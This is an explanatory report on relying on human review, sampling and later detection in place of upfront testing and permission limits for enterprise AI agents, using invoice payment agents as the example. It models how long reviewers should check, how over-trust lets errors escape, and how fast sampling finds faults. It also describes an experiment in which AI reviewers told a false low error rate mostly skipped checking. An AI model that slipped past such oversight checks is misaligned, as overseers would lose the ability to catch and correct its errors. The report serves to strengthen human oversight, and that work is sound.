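# Human review and later error detection in place of upfront control of enterprise AI agents

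## How human review and later detection differ from upfront control

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things such as send a payment or change a file. A company can test and restrict an agent before it does any real work. It can also let the agent start early and rely on people to approve its work, review it or watch for problems. Errors they miss may or may not show up later in the accounts. Companies often deploy agents before they have finished testing or restricting them, and count on people to make up for the missing controls. How far people can do this, and at what cost, is partly an old accounting question, but it is also partly new because agents work faster and less predictably than clerks.

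Accounts payable (AP), the department that pays suppliers, is a convenient example because vendors already sell agents for it. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes one that monitors a mailbox for incoming invoices, analyses them and shows drafts to a supervisor. Ramp, a finance software company, sells another and says its long-term aim is "zero-touch AP". In *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, the research firm Forrester sees the field moving from rule-based automation toward "supervised autonomy". A hypothetical company that pays 1,000 invoices a month might use an agent of this kind.

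### From deployment to month-end

Upfront control is anything the company settles before the agent starts work: testing, validation, narrow permissions, spending limits and forbidden actions. The accounts staff might test the invoice agent by running last year's invoices through it and comparing its entries with the ones they know to be right. They might restrict it by capping any single payment at $10,000 and giving it a login that can draft and send payments but cannot add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details. COSO, a committee of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, publishes widely used guidance on internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends that two people review any new document template before the system handles it in live use. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the manual that the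 US Government Accountability Office writes for federal managers, lists a simpler control, a unique number for each invoice. The number ensures that the agency can process each invoice only once, whatever the language model does.

A live agent receives an invoice for $4,200, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a payment. With a human in the loop, a clerk must approve or correct the draft before any money moves. The work this takes varies widely. In COSO's range, it runs from redoing everything the AI did to sampling exceptions according to risk. Two managers can also click the same button to approve a posting after doing different checks. COSO considers a manager to be relying on the AI if they look only at its output, but not if they redo the match on all items or a sample.

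In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The company could instead put a human on the loop, which means the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Suppose payments go out in one batch at four o'clock, and the clerk can pull any of them before then. If the clerk is away that afternoon, the payments go out anyway, whereas with a human in the loop they would wait for the clerk's approval.

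Reviewing a payment after the agent makes it gives up the chance to stop it. The agent pays, and the following week a clerk checks every payment or a sample of them. COSO suggests monthly sampling to check the accuracy of invoice extraction. Ramp's *Agentic payments explained* (2026) recommends a similar form of later detection, in addition to upfront limits. It assures customers that they stay in control "by setting the rules and monitoring outcomes" without approving each transaction.

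Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a person because it looks risky or uncertain. Microsoft's agent stops and asks for help when it cannot identify a supplier or classify an invoice line, and it needs human approval before it creates a new supplier record. Ramp's expense agents, according to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics*, approve low-risk expenses alone and alert people to suspicious receipts. COSO describes a reconciliation agent that posts an entry only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies, and sends everything else to a queue for people. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results to confirm accuracy.

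So escalation depends on upfront work that is easy to overlook. Someone has to choose the threshold and check it against real cases, or the company is only guessing which cases to escalate. COSO warns that generative AI can be wrong with high confidence, and those mistakes don't trigger escalation even when the threshold is good.

Downstream detection uses sampling, reconciliation, alerts, audits or complaints to find errors that got past these checks, after the agent has acted. In reconciliation, for example, accountants compare the company's record of payments with the bank's at month-end and investigate any differences. This finds a payment that nobody recorded, but not a payment of $4,200 on an invoice for $2,400, because the books and the bank both show $4,200. Finding that error requires comparing the payment with the invoice or the purchase order. Complaints also reveal some errors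 more reliably than others, because a supplier will phone if the agent forgot to pay it but may not if the agent paid it twice.

COSO describes a case in which a month-end review caught an error made by generative AI. An accounting team used the AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and did not record the month's expense. The team found the gap when it analysed variances at month-end. Closing the books took longer, and the next month needed an adjustment. The detection delay, meaning the time between an error taking effect and someone noticing it, was probably a few weeks at most, and the error affected the books without causing a payment. The team added alerts for changed billing patterns only after the error.

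Once money has been paid out, the last step is to recover it. The company asks for a refund, deducts the sum from the next bill, or has auditors search old payments for overpayments. American officials call the public-sector version "pay and chase", in which the government pays first and pursues fraud afterwards. Program Integrity Alliance's *Prioritizing Prevention* (2026) argues that prevention is often much more effective but harder to quantify, and that federal agencies favour pay and chase because they judge anti-fraud work by the money it recovers. The argument is weaker for an overpaid supplier who wants next month's order, because that supplier has less reason to disappear than a fraudster. But prevention is also hard to measure in a company, since a team that reviews payments can list the errors it found, while the colleague who set the payment cap can't list the errors it prevented.

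Review is hard to measure for a related reason. Suppose the agent gets 20 of its 1,000 invoices wrong and the clerk stops 14. A check's catch rate is the share of the errors reaching it that it stops, so the clerk's is 70 percent. If the other six also pass every later check, they are escaped errors. The company sees the 14 but cannot directly see the full 20. To measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, it can plant known ones in the work, called seeded errors.

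### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Accountants sort controls mainly by timing. A preventive control acts before an unwanted event, and a detective control finds it afterwards. A corrective control repairs the damage or removes the cause.

Whether a control counts as preventive or detective depends on which event it is measured against. *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller, 2026) describes an agency buying goods from a vendor. It classifies a supervisor's approval before the purchase as preventive. Before the agency pays, staff compare the purchase order, the invoice and the receiving records. The Comptroller classifies this comparison as detective, presumably because the purchase has already happened, but it is preventive relative to the payment. GAO notes that many controls can serve as either kind depending on when and how managers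 use them.

A clerk's approval before payment is therefore a preventive control in the accounting sense, because it comes before an error takes effect. It is not an upfront control, because the clerk reviews work the agent has already done, while upfront control applies before the agent starts. A company that confuses the two can truthfully report preventive controls over its agent when its only control is the clerk's approval.

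| Stage | Control on the invoice agent | Accountant's term | Position of a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Tests on old invoices; payment cap; no right to add suppliers | Preventive | Does not exist yet |
| Draft ready | Clerk approves or corrects; agent escalates doubtful cases | Preventive | A draft on a screen |
| Days after payment | Clerk reviews all payments or a sample | Detective | Money with the supplier |
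| Month-end | Reconciliation; complaints from suppliers | Detective | Money gone for weeks, books possibly wrong |
| Later | Refund; recovery audit; new rule for the agent | Corrective, though a recovery audit also detects | Partly or wholly reversed, or lost |

GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, since these generally use resources most efficiently, and then add detective controls as needed. In "rare situations" where a preventive control would work better but management cannot implement it, GAO says managers should strengthen their detective controls and speed them up. Private companies need not follow these federal standards, but the same reasoning applies to them. A company that releases a half-tested agent is routinely in the situation GAO considers rare, so it needs to detect errors faster than it would with software it had checked. GAO adds that a detective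 control's effectiveness depends on how promptly the organization corrects what it finds, so an alert left unread for a month has little value.

### Straight-through processing

In straight-through processing, a case runs from start to finish without human involvement. The straight-through rate is the share of cases handled this way. Much of the financial argument for agents depends on this rate, because a case that needs a clerk takes up the clerk's time and finishes later.

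Every mandatory approval limits how high the rate can go. In the example of the 1,000 invoices, again with invented numbers, 40 exceed the $10,000 cap, so the agent cannot pay them and the rate can be at most 96 percent. If the company then requires approval for anything over $5,000, another 110 invoices stop and the maximum falls to 85 percent. If it also requires approval for all new suppliers, that rule covers 80 invoices, but the earlier rules already stop 30 of them, so the maximum falls to 80 percent. In general, if *N* is the number of cases and *A* is the number that at least one rule sends to a person, the rate cannot exceed 1 − *A*/*N*. A new rule lowers this maximum only by the share of cases that no other rule already stops. If every payment needs approval, the rate is zero, even if the clerk never changes anything.

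The cap lowers the rate in the same way as the approval rules, so upfront control also has a drawback on this measure. Governments make the same trade-off. GAO describes systems that approve lower-risk transactions automatically and flag others for manual review.

A high straight-through rate does not mean accurate work, since an invoice with an undetected error can still count as straight-through. Ramp reports that its agent gets 85 percent of accounting fields right the first time, but this is the vendor's own figure and covers fields, not invoices. If each invoice had five such fields and errors were independent, only 44 percent of invoices (0.85⁵) would have every field right. Errors probably cluster in difficult invoices, which would make the true share higher.

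### Why companies do not test everything first

Mitchell and colleagues describe the basic obstacle to testing an agent until it is safe. Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible action sequences in advance. Their number grows very quickly with each added step. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of eight steps has 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences, before accounting for differences between invoices. The agent would never produce most of these sequences, but the tester does not know beforehand which ones it will.

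Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, point out in *AI Assurance* that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and that a provider can update the underlying model without the customer changing any code. They conclude that testing, even when repeated, reduces risk but cannot prove an agent correct, and that it must continue after release. They also want testers to check the agent's steps as well as its answer, because an agent can reach a correct result by a faulty route and fail the next time.

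A test without mistakes proves little about how an agent will perform in use. An invoice agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of handling 300 test invoices without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰). The test therefore cannot comfortably rule out such an agent, which would make about ten mistakes a month at 1,000 invoices a month. This calculation also assumes that next month's invoices resemble the test set, but they may not, as when the supplier in COSO's case changed its billing schedule.

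Mitchell and colleagues write that testing multi-step behaviour costs substantially more than testing single answers, enough to make reliable coverage "economically infeasible for most deployers". They give no figure, and their paper is a position paper arguing for better support of human overseers. A large bank may well be able to afford such testing even if a small manufacturer cannot.

Companies also face pressure to deploy agents quickly. Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises on such projects, describes business and technology leaders who rush to capture the value of AI, bring in legal and risk staff too late to shape the project, and then meet resistance at the final approval. It considers slow deployment itself a strategic risk. A company that bought an agent to cut this year's costs saves nothing while the agent is in testing. Bain still expects companies to need stronger controls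 on models and processes as people leave the workflow.

### Testing and permission limits are separate choices

These are all reasons why a company cannot test everything, but they are much weaker reasons to test nothing, and they barely apply to permission limits. The $10,000 cap holds for all 100 million sequences, so nobody has to predict which one the agent will follow. The cap does have to be enforced by the payment system, outside the model. If it were only written in the agent's instructions, the company would have to test whether the agent complies.

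A company can therefore relax either testing before release or limits on an agent's access while keeping the other strict. It might release an agent after a week of trials but let it pay only existing suppliers, in small amounts. Or it might test an agent for months and then give it full access to the bank account. Calling both "deployment without upfront control" would hide which control the company kept. Whether to require approval for an agent's actions is a separate choice. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists approval gates and permissions separately among the parts of an agent's harness, the software that surrounds the model.

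Limits also cannot prevent errors that an agent makes while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent could wrongly pay $4,200 to a genuine supplier, and limits tight enough to make that impossible would also stop it from paying bills. For these errors, a company depends most on testing, reviewers and later detection.

For an agent that does one kind of work, with known permission limits and a known amount of testing, the case for relying on human review and later detection depends on three questions. What share of its errors do people and automatic checks stop before they take effect? How soon does someone find the others, and how much of the loss can the company still reverse? Compared with letting the same agent run unchecked, how much staff time and delay does checking add, and how many cases no longer go straight through? Relying on people makes economic sense where the escaped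 errors and the checking together cost less than upfront control would have cost, including the returns the company would have given up while it waited. The comparison only helps if no single escaped error is large enough to ruin the company.

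## Theory: how much checking pays

A reviewer who reads a draft slowly catches more errors than one who skims it, so a company that relies on review has to decide how long a check should take. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives an answer from a short mathematical model. Lijo is an independent researcher who also works on a commercial AI product, and prepared the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. Most of the mathematics comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s, and readers can check the steps by hand.

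### The break-even cost of an error

Lijo starts with two measurements that need no model. A company times some tasks done with the agent and comparable tasks done without it, until someone hands over the finished work. An auditor who does not know which tasks used the agent then looks for errors in both groups. Time saved is one minus the ratio of the average time with the agent to the average time without it. Excess escaped errors are the share of finished work with an error in the agent group minus the same share in the other group. This number can be negative, because an agent may catch mistakes that clerks would have made alone.

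The choice is easy when the agent is both faster and no worse, or both slower and no better. In the remaining cases the company needs a price for an error, and Lijo calculates the one at which the decision flips:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

If an agent saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if fixing an escaped error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, on average. For consultants working on a task that suited the model badly, Lijo uses published results to calculate a break-even point of only about 48 minutes.

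Measuring only the time an analyst spends on a task leaves out the later work of fixing missed errors. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

### Deriving the best length of a check

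Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and the reviewer spends *V* minutes checking it. If there is an error, the time needed to find it varies, with an average of κ minutes. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*s*(*V*) = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

With κ = 5, a five-minute check finds 63 percent of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86 percent. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before. Correcting an error that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes, which someone else often has to spend. The expected total, leaving out the time to instruct the agent and wait for it, is

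*V* + *q* × *s*(*V*) × *R* + *q* × (1 − *s*(*V*)) × *c*

which is the same as

*V* + *qc* − *q*(*c* − *R*) × *s*(*V*)

Another minute of checking costs one minute. It saves *q*(*c* − *R*) × e^(−*V*/κ)/κ minutes on average, and this saving shrinks as the check goes on. The reviewer should stop when the saving has fallen to one minute. Setting the two equal and solving for *V* gives

*V* = κ × ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/κ)

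The result is positive only if *q* is above κ/(*c* − *R*). Below this threshold, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the best amount of checking is zero.

Above the threshold, the share of drafts that still contain an error after the best check is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ). Substituting the best *V* makes *q* cancel, which leaves κ/(*c* − *R*), the threshold itself. So a well-informed reviewer lets errors through at the same rate whether the agent is bad or fairly good. The value of one more minute of checking depends only on how many errors are still hidden, so the reviewer stops at the same number of hidden errors each time but takes longer to reach it with a worse agent.

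### An example with ten-hour errors

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. For an agent that gets 5 percent of its drafts wrong, the best check lasts 5 × ln(5.9), or about 8.9 minutes. The table gives the best length for other error rates.

| Agent's error rate | Best check (minutes) | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
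|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 |

A company that replaces an agent with a 5 percent error rate with one that has a 2 percent error rate therefore gets faster work, but about as many errors escape review. Its reviewers' catch rate should fall from 83 to 58 percent, and a manager who tracks only that figure could easily see the drop as carelessness.

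Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that escape. If showing the purchase order beside the invoice halved κ to 2.5 minutes, escaped errors would fall to about 4 per 1,000. With the 5 percent agent, the best check would also shorten to 6.2 minutes.

The model also gives a rough value for upfront control. Suppose more testing before release would cut the error rate from 5 to 2 percent. Each draft would then take 4.9 fewer minutes in total, counting checks, corrections and escaped errors. At 1,000 invoices a month, that saves about 81 hours a month, so the testing is worth doing if it takes less time than it saves over the agent's working life. A payment cap instead limits the damage from an escaped error. If it halved *c* to 300 minutes, the best check of the 5 percent agent would take 5.3 minutes instead of 8.9, so more errors would escape but each would do less damage.

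Checking also limits how much faster the work can get. If an invoice takes 30 minutes by hand and a clerk takes 8.9 minutes to check the agent's version, the whole job can be at most 3.4 times faster, even if the agent works instantly.

### When the reviewer trusts the agent too much

All this assumes the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose the true rate is 5 percent, but the reviewer believes it is 0.5 percent. That is below the threshold, so the reviewer checks nothing. Processing time falls by 9.3 minutes per task, of which 8.9 are checking and the rest corrections, and a manager who looked only at processing time would count this as an improvement. But all 50 errors per 1,000 drafts now escape instead of 8.5, which adds 24.9 minutes of later work per task. The net loss is about 15.6 minutes per task, or 260 hours a month at 1,000 invoices.

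A reviewer who trusts the agent too little loses less than one who trusts it too much. A reviewer who believes the same agent is wrong half the time would check for 20.4 minutes and lose about 7 minutes per task overall. For a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor *m* but still checks a little, Lijo gives the loss as κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*), or 33.5 minutes for a factor of ten. In the example, a reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold does any checking only if the true rate is above about 8.5 percent.

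Misjudging the time lost to an escaped error has the same effect as misjudging the error rate, because the reviewer's decision depends only on the product *q*(*c* − *R*). A clerk who knows that the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, but thinks an escaped error wastes 69 minutes when it actually wastes 600, also checks nothing.

The clerk may even be right about the 69 minutes, if that is the part of the loss that the clerk bears. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest between worker and employer. A worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI without checking the result, or hand it over and check. The employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does, so a worker who judges the odds correctly may still check less than the employer wants. A better AI can then make things worse, because workers who are poor at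 checking switch from doing the task themselves to passing on the AI's work unread. In the model, the employer can reduce the problem by paying workers for checking that it can observe.

Huang and colleagues also fit their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, which cut the reading time by about a third. A difference of two cases is far too small to show a real decline, and the fit is only meant to show how a company could estimate the model from its records. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, arguing that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking stays expensive, firms come under pressure to deploy work that nobody has verified.

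Some evidence suggests that trust affects human checkers in this way. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched images where a mock model had drawn boxes around supposed targets. Those who overestimated the model's accuracy did much worse on targets it had missed. But the experiment compared people who happened to hold different beliefs, so carelessness might have led some participants both to misjudge the model and to search badly.

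### How much evidence it takes to stop checking

Under the model, an agent with an error rate below the threshold should not be reviewed at all, but it is hard to know that an agent's rate is that low. A run of 300 correct test invoices cannot comfortably rule out a 1 percent error rate, and a lower threshold needs a longer run. By the same calculation, Lijo finds that ruling out rates above 0.85 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 352 audits (0.9915³⁵² ≈ 0.05), all on the same kind of task and all without an error. At that confidence level, the number of audits needed is roughly three divided by the threshold.

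An ordinary review is not good enough to count as one of these audits. The 8.9-minute check misses 17 percent of errors, so the company would need about 425 clean results from it instead of 352.

A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. One with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, which is safe to leave unchecked in this example, has only a 17 percent chance of getting through 352 audits without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is about 70 percent. The company could plan from the start to tolerate one error, but it would then need about 560 audits.

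For the company with 1,000 invoices a month, the agent handles enough invoices for 352 audits in about eleven days. A company that uses an agent for 20 contracts a year would need more than 17 years to reach that number. The count may also have to start again whenever the provider changes the underlying model. So a company that skips testing before release cannot safely skip review too, at least until it has done equivalent testing after release by thoroughly auditing a few hundred live cases.

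### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions in an experiment with AI reviewers rather than people. One Claude model drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures on three companies, and another reviewed them. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data was collected, so neither Claude model could have memorised them. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or two swapped digits.

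The reviewer could look up one line of a financial statement at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600. A full check took 27 minutes on this scale and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong. Lijo set the hypotheses before the main run of 540 sessions but did not record them in an outside registry.

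In the test of over-trust, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error. Reviewers who knew this let no wrong figure through. Others were falsely told the rate was 3 percent, and they looked nothing up in 29 of their 40 reviews. A wrong figure got through in 9 of those 40 briefs (22.5 percent). Based on the times assigned in the instructions, false confidence saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes afterwards.

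The reviewer missed these errors because it did not look up the lines that would have exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified and then checked nothing.

In the other test, reviewers were told the true error rate. They checked more when it was higher, as the model predicts, but in 96 percent of reviews they made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2 percent error rate three in four checked nothing, at 5 percent about half checked everything, and from 10 percent upward all of them did. This all-or-nothing checking wasn't quite optimal, because a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors. Lijo estimates that one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft over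 either extreme at a 5 percent error rate, and less than one minute at 2 percent.

The experiment provides little evidence about reviewers that have to judge the stakes themselves, because its reviewers were given the costs in their instructions. It is also unclear how well they would catch natural errors, since the drafting model made none in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison, having a second model review the drafting model's work cost 2.2 times as much as letting the stronger model write the brief alone.

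### More than one error in a draft

The model allows at most one error per draft, but an invoice can have both a wrong amount and a wrong account code. If the reviewer finds each error independently and the errors' costs add up, the average number of errors per draft replaces *q*, and the threshold and the constant escape rate still hold.

The gains from checking hold only if the reviewer keeps looking after finding an error. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* describes an aircraft engine blade with two defects. A professional inspector found the larger one and moved on, while an engineer kept searching and found both. This is only one blade, and stopping made some sense because one defect is enough to reject it. But if a reviewer corrected one error on an invoice and stopped, a second error would go through.

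Stopping early changes the results slightly even when there is only one error to find. Lijo calculates that in this case errors escape in 0.84 percent of drafts for an agent with a 2 percent error rate, and in 0.60 percent for an agent with a 30 percent error rate. Slightly more errors therefore escape with the better agent, but the escape rate is nearly constant across the agent error rates a company would probably accept.

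### Other ways that checking might work

The exponential detection curve has some support from human inspectors. *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* found that the curve fitted search times well in an experiment with 28 participants (*R*² = 0.946). But the fitted curve starts only after about 53 seconds, which suggests that very short checks find almost nothing. With such a delay, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is somewhat above Lijo's threshold, though the constant escape rate still holds when reviewers do check.

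It fails for a reviewer who works through a fixed list and can finish it. Suppose a complete check takes 15 minutes, finds every error and makes steady progress throughout. Each minute is worth as much as the last, so the best policy is to check everything or nothing. If each missed error wastes ten hours, a full check is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 15/590, or 2.5 percent. An agent with a 3 percent error rate would get a full check, and no errors would escape. An agent with a 2 percent error rate would get no check, and 20 errors per 1,000 drafts would escape. The more accurate agent would save time overall but leave more errors in the finished work.

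In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect circuit boards under varying defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans. When there was one fault to find, how long they searched depended only on the type of fault, not on the defect rate.

Radiologists searched for longer when they expected more of the images to be abnormal. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, reanalysed two studies in which 22 radiologists each read 30 chest images. Half the images were abnormal, but the researchers gave the readers different figures for that share. Readers who expected 30 percent spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image, and those who expected 73 percent spent 17 to 18. If both groups searched at a steady pace and stopped at the same level of remaining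 doubt, the readers who expected 30 percent covered only about half of each image.

Some errors may be impossible to find by reading the draft, such as a payment on a well-made fake invoice. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes such errors in a similar model. If a share *u* of errors is undetectable, the best check lets through the threshold rate plus *u* × *q*, where *q* is the agent's error rate. When a fifth of errors are undetectable, about 1.8 percent get through from an agent with a 5 percent error rate, and about 1.2 percent from one with a 2 percent rate. A better agent therefore leaves fewer errors after checking, and testing before release is worth more than in the basic model.

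Lijo also assumes that reviewers stay just as good at finding errors when errors become rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images had one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to report one, while their ability to tell targets from other things does not reliably change.

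This reluctance would make review of a good agent less effective than the model predicts. The effect may be weaker in an office, since Caruso and colleagues found it to be larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right, and clerks seldom get that feedback. The researchers also found signs that small studies exaggerate the effect.

The result about trust is the most robust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who thinks errors are rarer checks no longer and lets through at least as many errors. The size of the loss, but not its direction, depends on the exponential curve.

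### An uncertain cost of error

Few companies know how much they lose from an escaped error, and Lijo does not try to measure it. If a company cares only about its average loss, it can set the checking time from the average loss per escaped error. Suppose 99 in 100 escaped errors each lose the company 100 minutes and the other loses it 50,000. The average is 599 minutes, and the best checking time is almost the same as before. But if reviewers can see which drafts carry the largest risks, they should spend more time on those. If an error in a draft from the 5 percent agent would lose the company 6,000 minutes, reviewers should check that draft for 20.5 minutes.

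The average may also change with the length of the check. Bartolucci and Vivo note that careful reviewers may catch the worst errors first, so the errors that escape a long check may cost less than *c* suggests. Long checks would then be worth less than the formula implies, and short checks more.

The value of a reviewer's minute also varies, because time spent on one draft delays the others in the queue. If the delay doubles that value at month-end, the threshold in the ten-hour example rises to about 1.7 percent, and twice as many errors escape. In one case that Bartolucci and Vivo calculate, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the reviewer's cutoff for checking a draft rises from an 11 percent chance of error to 33 percent. The cutoff rises in their model because the reviewer's time becomes more valuable when there are more errors to find, not because the reviewer is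 tired or careless.

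## Theory: when catching an error later is enough

Lijo's model takes the loss from an escaped error as a fixed number, but the loss also depends on what happens afterwards. A company that notices a wrong payment the same afternoon can stop the agent and ask for the money back. By year-end the agent may have repeated the mistake hundreds of times. For a fault that keeps producing errors until someone stops it, the expected loss is

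rate of action × error rate × detection delay × loss per error × share the company cannot recover

The rate of action is the number of actions the agent completes per day, and the error rate is the share of those actions that are wrong and pass every earlier check. Multiplying the two gives the number of escaped errors per day. The delay ends only when the errors stop, which may be well after someone notices the first one, because the agent can keep acting while staff look for the cause. The loss per error is the total damage before any recovery, and the last factor is the share of that damage that refunds and corrections do not recover.

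These factors affect each other. A supplier may spend the money or close down while the error goes unnoticed, so doubling the delay can more than double the loss.

### How long sampling takes to find a fault

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day. A fault appears one morning, and from then on 0.5 percent of the payments are wrong, at $400 each. The company can recover 80 percent of that money. At the end of each day, a clerk checks 50 randomly chosen payments.

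The chance that none of the 50 is wrong is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78 percent, so the clerk has a 22 percent chance of finding the fault on any given day. On average, finding it takes 1/0.22, or about 4.5 days. If the clerk recognises only half of the errors in the sample, the daily chance falls to 12 percent and the average rises to about 8.5 days. With the 4.5-day average, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.005 × 4.5 × $400 × 0.2, or $1,800.

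| Daily sample | Errors the clerk recognises | Average delay | Loss if 80% is recoverable | Loss if nothing is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 4.5 days | $1,800 | $9,000 |
| 50 | Half | 8.5 days | $3,400 | $17,000 |
| 100 | All | 2.5 days | $1,000 | $5,100 |

The last column could describe an agent that sends 1,000 emails a day and discloses confidential prices to the wrong person in 0.5 percent of them. Finding such an error later can only prevent the next one. If one disclosure cost the company $1 million, a clerk who noticed it within the hour would still be too late to save that money.

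Irreversible actions also justify larger samples. At two minutes per check, another 50 checks a day take 35 hours in a month of 21 working days. If one new fault appears each month, the extra checks save about $800 when most of the money can be recovered and about $3,900 when none can. The extra checking is therefore worth up to $23 an hour in the first case and $113 in the second.

Detection can take much longer than the average delay. The fault has an 8 percent chance of going undetected through ten daily samples, and a 29 percent chance if the clerk recognises only half of the errors.

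A rarer fault loses almost as much money in total, because it takes longer to find. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong, the fault would take 20.5 days to find on average and lose about $1,640. When the clerk checks one payment in 20 and recognises every error, about 20 wrong payments go out before one turns up in the sample, however slowly they accumulate. This does not hold for very common errors, where the interval between checks matters more than the size of the sample. A fault that made every payment wrong would lose $80,000 before the first daily check.

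The calculation also assumes that the errors share a cause and that finding one leads the company to fix that cause. Sampling does little about unrelated errors. If the agent made five unconnected mistakes a day, the clerk would find one every four days, and 95 percent would never appear in a sample. The company would have to rely on complaints and reconciliation to find the rest.

Even when the wrong payments share a cause, finding one does not identify the other 21 or so. To recover 80 percent of the money, about $7,200, staff have to review about 4,500 past payments, which takes 150 hours at two minutes each. Knowing the cause can greatly narrow the search, for instance to one supplier or one invoice format.

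### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fast system can cause ruinous losses before people work out what is wrong. Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router lost it over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The router was conventional software, not an AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, is the source for this account. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

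A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the installation. That server still held an old program that no longer counted how much of an order it had filled, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

Knight's staff received warnings in 97 e-mails that an internal system sent from about 8:01 that morning. The e-mails mentioned the old program, but the system was not designed to raise alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alert, could not stop orders and lagged when trading was heavy.

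People noticed something wrong almost at once, so the delay that mattered was in stopping it. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those run the old program too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. The unwanted positions reached some $6.65 billion. Had they grown evenly over that time, they would have passed the $2 million limit in under a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce it. The SEC concluded that an upfront control, a second technician's check of the installation, could have averted the event. It also faulted Knight for lacking another upfront control, an automatic link between its capital limits and its orders.

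### When a second check adds little

When companies doubt one check, they often add another. Suppose an automatic screen and a clerk each miss 10 percent of errors. If they fail independently, only 1 percent of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if the clerk misses exactly the errors that the screen misses, 10 percent still get through and the clerk's review catches no additional errors.

Most pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the screen misses ten of 100 errors, and the clerk misses three of those ten for the same reason. The clerk also misses a tenth of the other seven, so 3.7 errors get past both checks, nearly four times the one error expected if the checks were independent.

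A third check with the same blind spot would reduce the share of errors missed only to 3.07 percent, and no number of such checks could bring it below 3 percent. A check that misses half of all errors, but does so independently of the first two, would halve the share to 1.85 percent. Adding a different kind of check therefore helps more than adding a better version of an existing one.

Checks miss the same errors for several reasons. If a screen and a clerk compare an invoice with the same forged purchase order, both will approve it. A clerk who sees that the screen has passed an invoice may also read it less carefully. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) lists shared base models as a cause of linked failures among agents that look independent. An AI checker built on the agent's own model has the same weakness.

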